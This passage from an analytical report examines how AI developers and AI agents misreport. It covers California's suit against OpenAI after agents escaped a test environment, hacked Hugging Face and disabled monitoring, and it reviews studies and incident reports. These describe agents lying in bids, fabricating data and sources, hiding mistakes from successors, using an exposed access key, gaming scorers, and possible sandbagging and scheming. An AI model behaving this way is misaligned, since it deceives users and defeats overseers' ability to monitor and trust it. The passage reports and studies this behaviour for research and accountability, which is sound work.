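Monitoring figures are also less reliable because the agents may interfere with the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later, OpenAI published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

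In an invented example, an agent misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs, and in eight of those 10 it switches the monitor off first. The monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour when it is working, so the staff see about two alerts. If they tested the monitor on recordings of known misbehaviour, they would correctly find that it catches 90%, and would conclude that about two runs had gone wrong. The 90% figure is accurate for recordings, which can't switch the monitor off, but the developer would mislead readers by presenting it as the share of real misbehaviour that the monitor catches.

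OpenAI itself disclosed the weakness. Describing the monitoring as robust before anyone there had reason to suspect the problem would have been an honest error, but repeating the description afterwards without a correction would be much harder to excuse. The dates of OpenAI's assurances and internal discoveries are therefore central to the lawsuit California brought the following month.

### California's suit against OpenAI

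Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The suit arose from an attack in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes them but may not know them first-hand.

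Many of the allegations concern poor security, which is not in itself deceptive. The deception charge is based on differences between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. In the complaint's introduction, the state paraphrases OpenAI's assurances and contrasts them with the following conduct.

| Assurance, as the state describes it | Conduct the state alleges | What OpenAI has acknowledged |
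|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| Its test environments were strong enough to keep models from breaking out | It used a flawed environment that agents could exploit | Its agents broke out |
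| It monitored its models robustly | It lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing | Its agents could disable monitoring. The state says OpenAI also admitted the 80 incidents to the attorney general's office |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It removed safeguards from models in testing and broke its own internal policies | It has since strengthened its safeguards, which doesn't concede either allegation |

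The last row combines switching off a model's safeguards during tests with breaking an internal policy. Developers have a good reason to switch off safeguards in some tests, because they learn little about whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to try. With the safeguards off, it is more important to isolate the test environment. Breaking an internal policy is harder to defend, particularly if the company had cited the policy to reassure the public.

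NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the attack, OpenAI acknowledged it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This is good evidence that oversight was incomplete, but weaker evidence that the company's public statements were deliberately false, because the researchers who wanted more monitoring may have had no part in writing them. As with the engineer and the spokesperson, it matters who knew and whose knowledge counts as the company's.

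The complaint's phrase "ignored or missed" covers two possibilities, as the SEC's "knew or recklessly disregarded" did in the case against Nate's founder. If OpenAI's staff missed the signs that agents had escaped, they may have sincerely believed that the tests were under control, and they were careless at worst. If managers saw the signs and continued to promise constant oversight, they did not believe their own assurance. The state does allege that OpenAI "knowingly" developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but a company can know that its models are dangerous and still wrongly believe that it is containing them.

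Some of the assurances may also be too vague to be false. "Constant oversight" could mean that a person watches every run or that software records every action for someone to read later. A court would need to know what OpenAI said and what its customers would have understood by it. The claim that a test environment is isolated is more definite. Fifteen attorneys general had already disputed it in a joint letter of 4 August, saying that an agent had used a software vulnerability to reach the internet (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI could say that "isolated" described the design, but most readers would take it to mean that the agents inside could not get out.

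#### More than 80 incidents

According to NPR, California's suit says OpenAI lost control of its agents more times than it had disclosed publicly and more times than outside researchers had found. If so, a count based on public reports would have been too low. This would be misreporting by omitting or delaying incident reports, which makes the reporting gap negative.

But the count is hard to interpret, partly because the state describes it in different ways. The complaint refers to over 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. The attorney general's office also called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If an agent ignores an instruction to stop but harms nobody, that might count as a loss of control, but most people probably wouldn't call it a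 cyber incident. A reader who imagines 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face has probably been misled, whether or not the state intended it.

OpenAI says it has identified no other incident as severe as the July attack. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) reports this claim and the state's counterexample, an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. The complaint describes another serious case, in which swarms of agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. Even if OpenAI's claim is true, there could have been more than 80 less severe incidents. A useful report would state the severity of each incident and the number of test runs, since 80 failures in 10,000 runs would be far more alarming than 80 in 10 million.

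The state says OpenAI has obstructed its attempts to get this information. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI could have held those briefings without providing the information the state requested.

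OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also complained that the suit appeared to single out his company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that in September the company had also published rules for disclosing such incidents, promising to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

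OpenAI's assurances aren't true just because other laboratories have the same problem. The complaint about being singled out is stronger as an argument about incentives. NPR notes that California drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so a developer that published nothing would have given the state less to use. If laboratories learn from the suit that disclosure leads to prosecution, they may look for fewer incidents and report fewer of the ones they find. California can answer that the disclosures were incomplete and that it is also suing over what OpenAI withheld. Penalizing developers for failing to disclose incidents would help only if the state could detect the failure, so the dispute over the subpoena matters as much as the attack.

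#### Where the case stands

No court had ruled on the allegations at the time of these reports. Bonta discussed the suit in his weekly newsletter on 22 November. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentions no response from the court. OpenAI has so far responded through statements to the press.

The parties agree that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. The claims that OpenAI ignored warnings, broke its internal policies and misled the public remain allegations, and nobody has shown that it intended to deceive. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. If the parties settle before trial, much of that evidence may stay private.

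Other states accuse OpenAI of similar misstatements about ChatGPT. Florida's suit includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, and the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, these states accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. The states' claims are also unproven. If Florida could show that executives received the warnings and then told the public the opposite, it would have the kind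 of evidence of intent that the California case still lacks.

### The charge of exaggerated danger

Other critics accuse AI companies of making their technology sound more dangerous than it is. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks cited Anthropic's promotion of state AI laws, which he said hurt start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported SB 53, whose main requirements exempt smaller developers.

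Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, made a related charge the following month, after Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. He argued that people were using dubious studies to frighten the public so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

Both critics had interests of their own. Sacks worked for an administration that opposed state regulation of AI, and Meta had built much of its AI strategy on models that anyone could download. These interests don't show that the critics were wrong, and Anthropic's interest in favourable rules doesn't show that its warnings were false. Neither critic produced evidence that Anthropic's staff privately thought the danger was smaller than the company said.

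By September 2026, critics were accusing both OpenAI and Anthropic of exaggerating the incidents they had disclosed. In OpenAI's case, critics could point to its description of the Hugging Face attack as "unprecedented" and a "warning shot" for the world, and to its statement that its agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Such language might benefit a company by suggesting that its models are extraordinarily capable, and perhaps by encouraging rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

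Evidence for the attack itself, however, also comes from organisations other than OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also published a report.

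METR and Redwood study AI risks, so a sceptic might expect them to take the incident seriously, and they presumably depended on OpenAI for many of the agents' records. Hugging Face's view is harder for critics to dismiss, because the company hosts open-source models and its business could suffer from the rules that LeCun feared. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

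METR's independent findings also make some of the more dramatic interpretations less plausible. METR judged that the agents had attacked mainly to find out how the scorer in their evaluation worked. That behaviour is dangerous, but it is closer to extreme cheating on a test than to a rebellion, and METR did not find that the agents wanted to escape human control.

California objects to the dramatic version for a different reason. It argues in its complaint that OpenAI's "self-serving statements" helped create a science-fiction story about rogue machines, when the attack was a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. On this view, OpenAI may have described the agents' abilities accurately and still misled people about why the attack succeeded. Calling the incident unprecedented makes it sound harder to prevent. The phrase "that no human directed" is true of each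 step the agents took, but people chose the models, built the environment and decided how closely to watch it.

If OpenAI exaggerated the incident for advantage, the tactic has also harmed it. Its disclosures contributed to California's investigation and lawsuit, and fifteen other states have demanded that it preserve its records. Mint reports that several nonprofits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to stop them from developing more advanced models, based partly on warnings by the industry's own leaders. If OpenAI had expected these consequences, it would have had good reason to play the incident down. But it may not have expected them, or it may have been willing to accept years of lawsuits in return for rules that protected its position. In the early-warning model, suspicion of such motives is enough to make honest warnings less persuasive.

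The evidence from Hugging Face can't settle the charge that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. It attributed the breaches to tests it had set up incorrectly, which is an unflattering and mundane explanation for a company accused of exaggeration. Its critics would have a much better case if they could show that the organisations had suffered less than Anthropic claimed, or that its engineers had rated the breaches as minor before its executives described them as serious. A case against OpenAI would need the same kind of evidence, and the public record of the Hugging Face attack doesn't contain it.

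## AI systems that misreport to rivals, users and evaluators

In the disputes described so far, a company or one of its executives stated the figure. AI agents also make statements that others act on when they bid for work, tell users what they have finished, and answer evaluators' questions about what they can do. Researchers can often read what an agent wrote just before it made a false statement, which they can rarely do with an executive. But much of the evidence comes from experiments, and in some of them honesty was a losing strategy.

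### Bidding for contracts

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each scenario includes a client's requirements and private profiles of two bidders' true skills, costs and timetables. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge as little as $3,500 but needs 21 days. A senior developer needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise to meet both conditions. If the junior developer promises delivery in 14 days, the reporting gap is −7 days, and the client can't detect it.

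OpenAI's GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner based only on the bidders' statements. It also played an auditor, which compared each statement with the bidder's profile and had no influence on the choice. Two human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with the client's choice 96% of the time and mostly agreed with the auditor about which statements were deceptive.

Six models acted as bidders. In some runs, Ying and colleagues gave them explicit permission to misrepresent their profiles, and in others told them only to highlight their strengths and persuade the client. They let an agent "evolve" once, by having it read the record of a five-round session, write down why it had won or lost, and revise its own instructions. They did not retrain the underlying model, and only one of the two bidders revised its instructions. The table shows agents without permission to deceive, before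 and after the revision.

| Model | Sessions with a falsehood | Turns with a falsehood | Contracts won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% | 6% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% | 4% → 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% | 8% → 44% |
| Kimi K2 | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% | 2% → 32% |
| Grok 4 | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% | 10% → 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% | 4% → 20% |

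Ying and colleagues conclude that competition pushes agents towards deception even when nobody suggests it. Deception became more common for all six models, but it could not rise much because at least 84% of sessions already contained a falsehood before any agent had revised anything.

A change of format could account for much of the apparent rise in contracts won. The "before" results come from contests in which each bidder sent a single proposal, while the revised agents had learned from five-round sessions. In the single-proposal contests, the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 16%, although the client's instructions required it to name a winner. In multi-round debates between unrevised agents, they always add up to 100%. The turn counts are also hard to interpret. If a session consists of one proposal, the share of turns containing a falsehood must equal the share of sessions containing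 one, but the "before" figures for Qwen are 52% of turns and 88% of sessions.

In a smaller experiment with three models and 10 scenarios, Ying and colleagues used advice to steer the revisions. Some agents read that strict truthfulness was a disadvantage, and others that lying would ruin their reputation. With the advice against strict truthfulness, Kimi won 90% of its contracts, and Gemini and Qwen won every contract in nine scenarios they had not seen before. With the advice against lying, Gemini won every contract in the original scenarios, but Qwen won 67% in the new ones. Ying and colleagues infer that deception transfers to new situations more easily than honesty.

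But the agents advised to be honest still made false claims. Gemini and Kimi each made more than five per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without advice. The paper defines this count as the number of distinct deceptive claims but treats it as a measure of rhetorical effort. All the agents also had permission to deceive, which contradicted the advice to be honest. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a truthful bidder would do.

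The arena also left out most of what deters a real contractor. Nobody had to deliver the work, so no client could discover on day 15 that the shop was unfinished. In the earlier condition for deterrence, the probability of detection and the penalty were therefore both zero, and a bidder benefited from a false bid whenever it won. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may miss the long-term effects of reputation. The simulation shows that current models readily lie under these conditions, but not how large a penalty would stop them.

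### Promises that rivals rely on

A developer's announced plan can be a key metric too. If a laboratory says it will pause training for six months, its rivals may rely on that number and slow down. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models keep such promises. Nine models played six standard games with three to five players. Each model saw its own public announcement and those of the other players, then chose its action in private.

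In one game, three players each have five tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally. If all three keep a promise to contribute everything, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one secretly contributes nothing, that player ends up with 10, the other two get 5 each, and the total falls from 22.5 to 20.

On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases. Qwen3-30B did so least often, at 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash most often, at 68.2%. The number of players made little difference. Shi and colleagues sorted the broken promises by who would gain or lose if everyone else kept their word. The last column of the table shows what share of each kind of opportunity the models took.

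| Kind | An example with three players | Taken |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win: the model gains and the group loses nothing | Two players have promised to do a chore that needs only one, and one of them backs out | 72.9% |
| Selfish: the model gains and the group loses | A player promises five tokens and contributes none | 38.4% |
| Altruistic: the group gains and the model doesn't | A lake collapses if the catch exceeds nine fish. The others have promised to catch nine, and a player who promised to catch two catches none | 27.7% |
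| Sabotaging: neither gains | All three have promised to catch three fish, and one catches four | 19.3% |

The models were much more likely to break a promise when doing so would not harm anyone else. The overall rate of broken promises includes these harmless cases, such as a player who promises to fish and then spares the lake. Some of the apparent sabotage may also have been a gamble. The study counts it as sabotage when the only player who promised to do a chore backs out, but that player may have hoped that someone else would step in.

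The experimenters assigned every announcement so that all nine models would face the same temptations, and told the models to maximise their own payout. On an intention-based definition, a promise deceives only if the person making it doesn't mean to keep it, and the models didn't make these promises themselves. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own. They may be right, but a model that chose its own words might also promise only what it already planned to do. The 56.6% measures how readily models break an assigned commitment when their instructions mention only the payout.

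### When a lie cannot help

An earlier study comes closer to misreporting in the strict sense, because the models had the true information when they sent their messages. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025), a model chose option A or B, then sent the other player a message in its own words before that player chose. The instructions never mentioned deception. A trial counted as deceptive if the message indicated one option and the model had chosen the other.

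The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A player who can make the other believe a false message will win. Taylor and Bergen then changed one thing at a time. In one version, every outcome was worth nothing to either player. In another, the other player had already chosen, so the message came too late to matter. In a third, the prompt added a reminder that lying is morally wrong. They ran each version 144 times with each of eight models. These are the deception rates of the five that deceived most in the main game:

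| Model | Main game | Nothing at stake | Message too late | Moral reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 22% | 17% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet | 28% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Claude Opus | 22% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

All five models deceived significantly less when deception could achieve nothing. The reminder also reduced deception, though the drop for Llama 3 70B could be due to chance. The other three models, which were smaller or older, rarely deceived in any version of the test.

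The version with the late message is the most informative because the players and payoffs stay the same and only the usefulness of a lie changes. A model that tended to misstate its own choice by mistake would have made the same number of false statements in both versions.

Other results are harder to explain as calculated lying. Stag Hunt is a cooperative game in which both players do best if both choose A, while B is safe but pays less. Only Claude Opus deceived significantly less often in Stag Hunt than in Matching Pennies. In 164 Stag Hunt trials a model said it would choose A but chose B, and in eight it did the reverse. In three-game series of Matching Pennies, Claude Opus deceived in 24 of 144 first games but only one of 144 third games. A purely self-interested player that knew the third game was the last would have had nothing to lose by lying in it.

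Taylor and Bergen also looked for a link with reasoning ability. Models with higher scores on a mathematics test showed a larger difference in deception between Matching Pennies and Stag Hunt, with a correlation of 0.81 across seven models, but two similar comparisons were not statistically significant. All eight models in the study are now old, so it is better evidence that deception can depend on incentives than of how often a current model would deceive.

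### Reports of work that nobody did

Users who delegate a job to an agent usually can't check every step, so they rely on its final report to decide whether to accept the work. Earlier evidence suggested that most unsupported numbers in papers by AI research agents were real results put in the wrong place. Some cases from 2026 are harder to explain as clerical errors.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, posted on 16 September 2026, included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. One concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents write summaries of their progress during long tasks so that another instance of the model can continue from them. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, an agent that had failed to find some historical data proposed fabricating plausible values and telling the user only if the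 user asked. Another agent noticed that the versions of some sources did not match their labels, and told its successor to omit any mention of the discrepancy.

OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during Sol's training and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra's. These percentages don't measure how often users received false reports, because one job can produce several summaries and an agent may never carry out a plan to conceal something. This monitoring would also miss an agent that concealed a mistake without writing down its plan.

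In another case, an unreleased model had to find revenue data but couldn't get it legitimately. According to Mediafax, the model used an access key left exposed in public code. This gave it only metadata, so it invented the values and claimed they came from the website it had been asked to use. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* also says the model fabricated earnings figures. OpenAI discovered the incident ten days after it happened. The false source makes the misreport worse, because a reader who trusts the website has no reason to doubt the numbers.

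An agent can also mislead readers about the source of accurate data. In a third case, an agent already had the data it needed but lacked a source that its browser could cite, so it uploaded its own file to a public service to create one. The upload succeeded, but the attempt to cite it failed. If the citation had worked, readers would have mistaken the agent's own copy for independent support, even if the figure was right.

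In another reported case, agents in separate training runs left notes for one another in a shared internal system and used them to improve their answers. OpenAI acknowledged that this can undermine the assumption that training and evaluation examples are independent. It could also make the statistics that developers publish wrong, even if no agent makes a false statement. For example, if one of 20 agents solves a problem and passes on the answer, a record of 20 successes would look like strong evidence of ability, when it might show only one success and 19 copies.

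OpenAI chose which cases to publish. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* includes the company's caution that these are individual instances, not a measure of frequency or a complete account. It also notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders reported them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures* dismisses the disclosure as an attempt to look responsible, but a company that only wanted to look good would have had little reason to publish the 2.15% figure. The individual cases are therefore probably more reliable than the overall impression they give.

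#### Nearly 700 incidents from X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, looked for such behaviour outside laboratories. With backing from the UK government's AI institute, it collected posts on X in which users described AI systems deceiving or disobeying them. Common Dreams (2026) reports that the centre found nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, and that their frequency rose almost fivefold over the period.

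Several of the incidents were false reports of work. Users complained that agents claimed to have fixed code they had not fixed, or produced metrics from data they had never analysed. An agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly said it had repaired a fault in a dashboard, then made up a dataset so that the dashboard would appear to work. For months, xAI's Grok told a user that human reviewers were considering their edits to its online encyclopedia. It supplied ticket numbers and promised a decision within 48 to 72 hours, but there was no such review. Claude Code deceived a competitor's system, Google's Gemini, by telling it that Claude Code's user had a hearing impairment, because Gemini had refused to transcribe a video.

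Greater use of AI agents could explain the fivefold rise, even if the agents became no more deceptive. Suppose one job in 100,000 leads to a complaint on X. If people gave agents 3 million jobs in October and 15 million in March, complaints would rise from 30 to 150 with no change in the agents' behaviour. Publicity about earlier incidents would also encourage people to post their own. But the method misses every false report that a user believed, so the true number of incidents could be far higher than 700. The study is a useful collection of examples, though it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

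The agents' confessions also deserve caution. CofounderGPT told its user it had been rushing to fix the problem so that the user would stop being angry. But the user had just accused it of lying, and a model that tends to agree with its user might produce an apology and a motive even if they were inaccurate. Grok's admission that it had misled its user has the same weakness. The evidence that the agents' claims were false is the broken dashboard and the missing review process, not the confessions.

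Most of the incidents had low stakes. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Common Dreams that companies overstate what their systems can do, and that this leads people to use them for riskier work. If he is right, developers' exaggerated claims make false reports by agents more likely, because agents given work they can't do have more failures to misreport.

### When reward hacking becomes a misreport

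Reward hacking means obtaining a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. A coding agent might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers without computing them. Reward hacking becomes misreporting when the audience believes the score measures the work and nobody corrects that belief. It isn't always misreporting, since someone may ask an agent to do this to find weaknesses in a scoring script.

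Suppose an agent passes 75 of 100 tasks, 60 by solving them and 15 by exploiting the scorer. For a customer who wants to know how many tasks it can solve, the reporting gap is 15 points. If the agent identifies all 15 in its report, the customer can subtract them and the gap disappears. If it identifies only five, a gap of 10 remains. If it writes that it solved all 75, it adds a false statement to a misleading score. An evaluator who publishes the score of 75 in good faith makes an honest error, even if the agent's conduct was deceptive.

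METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, so it could not settle on one estimate of the model's time horizon. The comparison covers how often METR caught the model breaking the rules of a task, not how often Sol would hide a shortcut from users.

METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so obvious. According to The Decoder, METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this behaviour, the monitoring would probably catch more serious problems too. But METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, Astra's lower rate of concealment in its summaries could mean that OpenAI's training improved, or that the agents stopped writing their intentions where a monitor would find them.

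This is also less reassuring for a customer than for a laboratory. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that companies sell highly capable agents on the promise that nobody needs to supervise them. A customer who reads only the last line may miss cheating that is obvious to a researcher reading the full record.

### Deliberate underperformance

Overstated scores can help an agent win a contract or satisfy a user, but a low score may be more useful when the agent is being evaluated. A model sandbags if it deliberately underperforms on a test or understates its abilities.

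Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and a model scores 30%. The regulator can't tell from the score alone why the model scored below the threshold.

| Cause of the 30% | Could the model have scored higher? | Who misreports? |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know the answers | No | Nobody |
| The evaluator used a poor harness or allowed too little time | Yes | The evaluator, by honest error, if it calls 30% the model's limit |
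| It openly refused the dangerous questions | Yes | Nobody, if the evaluator reports the refusals |
| The developer trained or instructed it to fail | Yes | The developer |
| It held back without any such instruction | Yes | The model |

Only the last row is sandbagging by the model. When the developer tells the model to score low, the model may be doing what its operator asked, and the regulator's complaint is against the company. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, because a developer can also reward low scores in training without giving any instruction. A refusal is easier to recognise, since the model states that it is withholding an answer.

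The evidence on sandbagging is thinner than the evidence on false bids or false reports. Ying and colleagues cite work showing that models can be trained to hide their capabilities. Models can therefore underperform selectively, but in those experiments the researchers caused the behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) goes further, reporting that OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found behaviour "consistent with scheming" in controlled tests of frontier models. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda, and deliberately failing a test would be one way to do it. That wording allows for other explanations, and controlled tests can't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

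Evaluators can also prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. If a model scores 30% under one set of conditions and 70% under another, it must have had most of the ability all along. But if it scores 30% every time, a better test might still have produced a higher score. Apollo's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows a related difficulty. According to Transformer, Apollo found that Sol was far less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to say it was being tested. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them just as often without saying so.

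Developers have more reason to investigate an unexpectedly low score in coding than in biology. Staff will look for the cause of a low coding score because it loses the company customers. But nobody at the company has much to gain by asking whether a model could have done better in biology, since a low score there lets the company release it with fewer restrictions. Scoring bugs that flatter a model survive because developers check welcome results less carefully, and the same habit would help a model's deception go unnoticed here.

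### Habits and incentives

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still argue that the deception is behavioural rather than strategic. Models learn from human writing, in which bidders exaggerate and employees say work is nearly done when it isn't, and further training rewards answers that please. On this view, training explains the misreporting without any of the models having had a strategy.

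The study of broken promises gives this objection some support. GPT-5.1 rated the models' stated reasoning in 20,428 cases on a five-point scale, from no mention of the announcement to explicit calculation, such as reasoning that nobody would see the deviation. Most models usually showed little awareness that they were breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that models more often fail by pursuing the payoff without reflection than by deceiving deliberately, but they add that their ratings can't capture reasoning that the models did not write down. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so many models may have left the promise out.

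Another example in OpenAI's disclosure supports the sceptic's view. A model from the Astra family inserted strange instructions into 27 of its summaries, including one for the next instance to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI saw no obvious reward for doing this. A model can apparently write text that looks like a plot without gaining anything from it.

In the bidding experiment, by contrast, agents that revised their strategy without advice deceived knowingly. According to their notes, Gemini chose to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%, and when asked afterwards, the agents correctly identified all of their deceptive statements. Agents that had read advice in favour of deception were less candid, and Gemini and Qwen failed to acknowledge about 30% of their deceptive statements. Kimi defended misleading claims about its alternatives as "bluffing" that is normal in bargaining.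 Carson's account would excuse two negotiators who each expect the other to bluff, but that excuse fails here because the client in the arena had instructions to consider what the bidders promised.

Even these notes are ambiguous, because an agent that has just read that it may misrepresent its profile will naturally discuss doing so, and may only be playing a role. Sol's summaries are stronger evidence because, as far as the published accounts show, nobody had asked for concealment. When the agent proposed inventing values and staying silent unless the user asked, it distinguished what was true from what the user would believe and chose the false version. That comes close to the definition of strategic deception in *From Hallucination to Scheming*. The agent's objective remains uncertain, since it may have been trying to finish the task, earn a reward or imitate a careless analyst.

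In Taylor and Bergen's games, the models responded to incentives described in the prompt, such as payoffs and timing, with no further training. This is evidence against a fixed habit of making false statements, but a habit can depend on context. A model may have learned from the many texts about simple games like these that players bluff in competitive games and have no reason to when the game is already decided. Taylor and Bergen accept that such scenarios probably appear in the training data, though they think their version with free messages is unusual enough to make copying less likely.

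Incentives can also work through training. Ordinary training may teach a model to put its reward ahead of its instructions. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI responded by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking with an added reward for confessing violations when asked. On request, the model disclosed where it had broken the rules in its latest response.

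This doesn't show whether models misreport out of habit or strategy, because the training may just have installed a new habit of confessing. It does weaken a more innocent explanation, that models misreport their work because they have no information about what they did wrong. A model that can correctly name its violation when asked must have had that information in some usable form. The difference between habit and strategy would matter more if developers came to rely on confessions. A model that confesses out of habit would probably admit large and small violations alike, but a strategic one could earn the reward for admitting small violations while hiding a large one.

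## Telling deception from honest error

An honest error is a misreport by someone who believed the figure and took reasonable care over it. An investigator who finds a wrong figure seldom gets a confession, and even a confession may be unreliable. She has to work from the published number, the results of any outside attempts to reproduce it, and perhaps some internal records. Before ruling out honest error, she has to check whether chance or a faulty test explains the gap between the published number and the outside results, and then find out what the reporter knew.

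### Is the gap more than noise?

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 80% of 500 tasks. An outside team runs the same model under the same harness on another 500 tasks of the same kind, and it solves 74%. Both scores contain some luck. The standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 500) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 percentage points, so the six-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors. If the model's true rate were the same in both tests, a gap this large in either direction would appear about one time in 40. With only 100 tasks in each test, the same six points would be about one standard error, which is unremarkable.

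An investigator who reruns 40 accurate figures should therefore expect one gap like this by chance. If she publishes only that one, she is selecting results herself.

Reusing the developer's own 500 tasks makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the model solves 365 tasks in both runs, 35 only in the developer's run and 5 only in the outsiders' run, which gives the same totals of 400 and 370. If the two runs were equally good, the 40 tasks with different outcomes should split about evenly, and a split of 35 to 5 is 4.7 standard errors from even. However, a model trained on those tasks would do well in both runs, so this comparison would not reveal the training.

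Many published comparisons omit even the simpler calculation. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

A gap of 2.3 standard errors is good evidence of a discrepancy but no evidence of intent. The developer may have tested a slightly different version of the model, published a lucky run, or trained the model on the test questions. Alternatively, the outside team may have made the mistake.

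### Is the instrument at fault?

Two teams can get exactly the same result and both be wrong if the test is faulty. Audits in 2026 found faults in a large share of the problems in three leading benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Auditor | What the auditor examined | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 of 500 problems, all of which a model often failed | 59.4% of the 138 |
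| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | 731 public tasks, with close review of 286 | 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731, depending on the reviewers |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | The whole benchmark | 42% |

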